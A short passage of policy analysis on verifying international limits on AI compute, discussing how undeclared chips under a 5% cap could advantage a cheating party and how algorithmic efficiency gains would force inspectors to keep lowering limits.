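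Undeclared chips matter more the further everyone else has cut back. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, only about 10% of the world's AI compute keeps running, so undeclared chips just under the 5% limit could provide half as much compute as all the chips still running legally. Nobody would be stopping their owner from training models on them. A milder cap would give a cheater a smaller relative advantage, but it would also keep everyone closer to danger.

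Chips bring no leverage in a merger while they stay hidden, so they are useful mainly to a party that plans to break the agreement or fears that the other side will. If inspectors found some, the other side would probably assume that the owner planned to break the agreement, even if the owner had kept them as insurance.

A cheater also needs less compute as algorithms improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 hidden chips could in two years do training that would take 9,000 today. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits and looking for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, although compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.
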